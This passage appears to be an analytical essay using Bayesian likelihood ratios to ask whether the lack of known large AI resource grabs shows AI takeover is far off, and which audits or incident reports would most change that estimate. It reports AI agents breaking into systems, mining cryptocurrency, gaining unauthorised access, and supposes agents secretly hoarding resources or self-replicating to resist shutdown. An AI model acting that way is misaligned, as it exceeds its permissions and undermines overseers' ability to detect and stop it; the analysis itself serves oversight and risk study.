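In this calculation, takeover is "near" if it happens within three years and "far" if it happens later or never. A gain is "large" if an AI system took money or computing power worth at least 10 million dollars without permission and held it for a month. No publicly known gain meets that definition. Truth Terminal's tokens were gifts that Ayrey held, and OpenAI's agents are not known to have held any valuable system for more than about eight days.

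The calculation needs two probabilities:

- *a* is the chance that a large gain has already happened, if takeover is near.
- *d* is the chance that the public would know about such a gain by now, and know that an AI system made it.

Assume for the moment that no large gain has happened if takeover is far. Then the absence of a known large gain is certain if takeover is far, and has probability 1 − *ad* if it is near. The likelihood ratio in favour of "far" is therefore

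1 ÷ (1 − *ad*)

The table applies this to someone who starts with a 30 per cent probability that takeover is near.

| What the person believes | *a* | *d* | Ratio in favour of "far" | New probability of "near" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The build-up is long and easy to see | 0.8 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 10.7% |
| The build-up is long but mostly hidden or unreported | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 26.5% |
| Large gains come late but are easy to see | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 28.1% |

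In the first case, *ad* is 0.72, so if takeover is near, there is a 28 per cent chance of seeing no large gain. The starting odds of "near" are 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 0.28 gives odds of 0.12, or a probability of 10.7 per cent.

All these inputs, including the 30 per cent, are illustrative. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using such rough numbers by comparing AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials to draw on. When doing nothing is itself a choice, people have to use imprecise and contested probabilities because they have no others. This is a good reason to do the calculation, but it doesn't make the result accurate to the decimal place.

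The argument from small gains assumes roughly the first case, where the record cuts the probability by nearly two thirds. A cut that large requires both *a* and *d* to be high. If *a* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.2, the estimate falls only to 29.6 per cent.

### What the three replies do to the numbers

If the selection reply is right, *d* is lower. If a gain has an even chance of being noticed, of being recognised once noticed, and of being published once recognised, *d* is 0.125. With *a* at 0.8, the ratio is then only 1.1.

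The concealment reply also lowers *d*, but specifically for AIs capable of taking over within three years. The relevant *d* is the chance of learning about a gain by such an AI, which may be much lower than the chance for an average agent. Alibaba's firewall caught ROME mining cryptocurrency, but this is weak evidence of whether a gain by such an AI would be discovered.

The trend reply lowers *a*. Suppose that, if takeover is near, it is equally likely in each of the next 36 months, and that a large gain must come 12 months before it. A large gain has already happened only if takeover is due within 12 months, so *a* is one third. If rapid progress shortens the gap between the gain and takeover to four months, *a* falls to 0.11. For *a* to be 0.8, the gap would have to be about 29 months.

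Slow publication makes this worse. With a three-month delay, only a takeover due within nine months would be visible today, so *ad* is 9 ÷ 36, or 0.25, and the estimate falls from 30 to 24.3 per cent. The whole reduction comes from the next nine months, whose share falls from 7.5 per cent to zero. The probability of takeover in the 27 months after that rises slightly, from 22.5 to 24.3 per cent, because the probabilities must add up to 100 per cent. With a four-month build-up and the same delay, only a takeover due within one month would be visible, and the estimate barely changes.

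El Louadi's sixty years have a similar weakness. In most of those years no AI system could have done the things he lists, even if a catastrophe were going to happen in 2028. Only the most recent years, when somebody might have seen an early sign, provide much evidence.

None of the three replies makes the absence of large gains evidence of danger. Since *ad* cannot be less than zero, the ratio cannot be less than 1, so the replies can keep the estimate at 30 per cent but cannot raise it.

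That result assumes that no large gain has happened if takeover is far off. This assumption is too strong, because a clumsy agent might steal 10 million dollars even if takeover is decades away. If *b* is the chance that a large gain has happened when takeover is far off, the ratio becomes (1 − *bd*) ÷ (1 − *ad*). With *b* at 0.3, the first case gives a ratio of 2.6 and an estimate of 14.1 per cent.

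The absence of known large gains would be evidence that takeover is near only if we were more likely to know of such gains when takeover is far off. In that case, news of a huge theft by an AI would have to count as evidence that takeover is far off.

### The record contains more than an absence

A search that fails to find one thing usually finds something else. Sober notes that people should then use the fullest description of what they found, not only the fact that they missed their target. In 2026 the public learned of no large gain, but it did learn that agents had broken into Hugging Face and become administrators inside OpenAI.

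Suppose an attack like that had a 60 per cent chance of happening by now if takeover is near and 30 per cent if it is far. Observing one would double the odds of "near". If the attack and the absence of large gains are independent under each hypothesis, together they would bring the probability of "near" to 19.4 per cent in the first case and 41.9 per cent in the second. Someone with the second case's beliefs could therefore end up more worried after reading the whole record, because of the attack rather than the absence of large gains.

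Seeing an event is often stronger evidence than not seeing one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares two systems in a test of 520 trials, one that causes harm once in 1,000 trials and a safer one that does so once in 2,000. Finding no harm is only 1.3 times as likely with the safer system as with the riskier one, while finding exactly one harm is 1.5 times as likely with the riskier system. If both systems cause harm a tenth as often, the ratios are 1.03 and 1.95.

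A larger test would fix this. At those lower rates, 100,000 trials without harm would favour the safer system by about 150 to 1. Even a test with an incident can favour the safer system. If the riskier system caused harm once in 100 trials, a single harm in 520 trials would favour the safer one by almost 7 to 1, because the riskier one should have caused about five. A few dozen incidents therefore mean little unless we know how many runs they came from and how many incidents a dangerous system would have caused in those runs.

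### Three conclusions, three different ratios

The record most strongly supports the claim that no AI holds great resources now. That claim is about the gain itself, so *a* drops out and the ratio is 1 ÷ (1 − *d*). For stolen money, where owners complain, *d* might be 0.9 and the ratio 10. Someone who gave a 10 per cent chance to a large secret holding should then lower it to 1.1 per cent. For copied data and passwords, *d* might be 0.2, and the same 10 per cent should fall only to 8.2 per cent.

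The record is much weaker evidence about whether today's AI could acquire great resources if it tried. For this question, *a* is the chance that an agent with the ability has already tried and succeeded. If *a* is 0.2, the ratio is only 1.2 even when *d* is 0.9.

A direct test gives stronger evidence because the testers tell the agent to try. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, made no money in any of its four runs. If a model with the necessary ability would profit in half its runs, it would have a 1 in 16 chance of failing all four. That gives a likelihood ratio of 16, assuming the runs were independent and the model was really trying. The conclusion is narrower, though, because it concerns only what one model could earn in four days.

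For the forecast that takeover is years or decades away, the three cases give ratios from 1.1 to 3.6. Even the largest would leave people with very different starting estimates far apart, moving one person from 60 per cent down to 29.6 and another from 5 per cent down to 1.5.

The lower estimates might not change what people should do either. *Big Bang, Low Bar* is named after the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously. A 10.7 per cent chance of takeover within three years would be far above any sensible bar.

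### Which observations would change the estimate most

In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects that probabilistic accounts don't fit sciences of the distant past, where researchers appeal to missing evidence even when they didn't much expect to find any. Brewer thinks these appeals are justified because they help researchers investigate auxiliary hypotheses, the further assumptions that connect a theory to what people should see. The formula above does give some weight to missing evidence even when finding it was unlikely, but Brewer's advice is still useful here, where the assumptions to investigate are the values of *a* and *d*.

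Audits of computing use could lower the estimate the most. If *a* is 0.8 and audits raise *d* from 0.2 to 0.9 without finding a large gain, the estimate falls from 26.5 to 10.7 per cent. Auditors would have to check both AI developers and cloud providers, comparing what processors were doing with what staff had asked them to do.

A search of records can turn up cases nobody knew about. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of old test transcripts that found Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. But BTW Media points out that Anthropic didn't publish its full search method or an analysis of the cases it might have missed. Without these, outsiders can't tell how far to trust the apparently clean transcripts. An auditor could find out by planting 20 harmless fake cases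 in the logs. If the search found 18 of them, *d* for cases of that kind would be about 0.9.

**Compulsory incident reports** would mainly raise the chance that a case somebody has noticed gets published, but only if the reports became public. Those made under the European Union's AI Act don't automatically do so. Regulators can also see things that outsiders can't. Bollinger and colleagues rate the feasibility of detecting an AI system copying itself across infrastructure as low from open sources but high with regulatory access. If a company can be fined for not reporting incidents, its silence is better evidence that it has found none than if reporting were voluntary.

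**Failed attempts at hidden saving** could raise the estimate the most. These are cases where an agent is caught having put aside money or computing power for later, with no task that called for it. Even a tiny amount would matter, because it would be evidence of what the agent was trying to do. Suppose such a discovery in the next few years has a 50 per cent chance if takeover is near and a 10 per cent chance if it is far. One confirmed case would raise the estimate from 26.5 to 64.3 per cent, while a thorough search that found none would lower it to 16.7 per cent. Investigators would first have to rule out ordinary explanations, such as a forgotten script or an instruction from a user.

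**Slow replicators** might give people enough warning to act. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, expect that an AI spreading through household devices would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off. But if it doubled only every three days, it would reach about 1,000 devices after a month and a million after two, so defenders would have a month between those sizes to notice it. If it doubled every 50 minutes, they would have a little over eight hours.

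Discovering a self-replicating AI would be weaker evidence that takeover is near than it sounds. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems, and ordinary malware has spread between computers for decades. A small, slow replicator could easily appear even if takeover is far off. If the chance of seeing one is 60 per cent when takeover is near and 40 per cent when it is far off, finding one raises the probability that takeover is near from 26.5 per cent to only 35.1 per cent.

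What happened next would be more informative. A replicator would add little to the case for "near" if internet providers removed it within two weeks, but a great deal if it kept growing despite a serious clean-up or started acquiring money and better computers.
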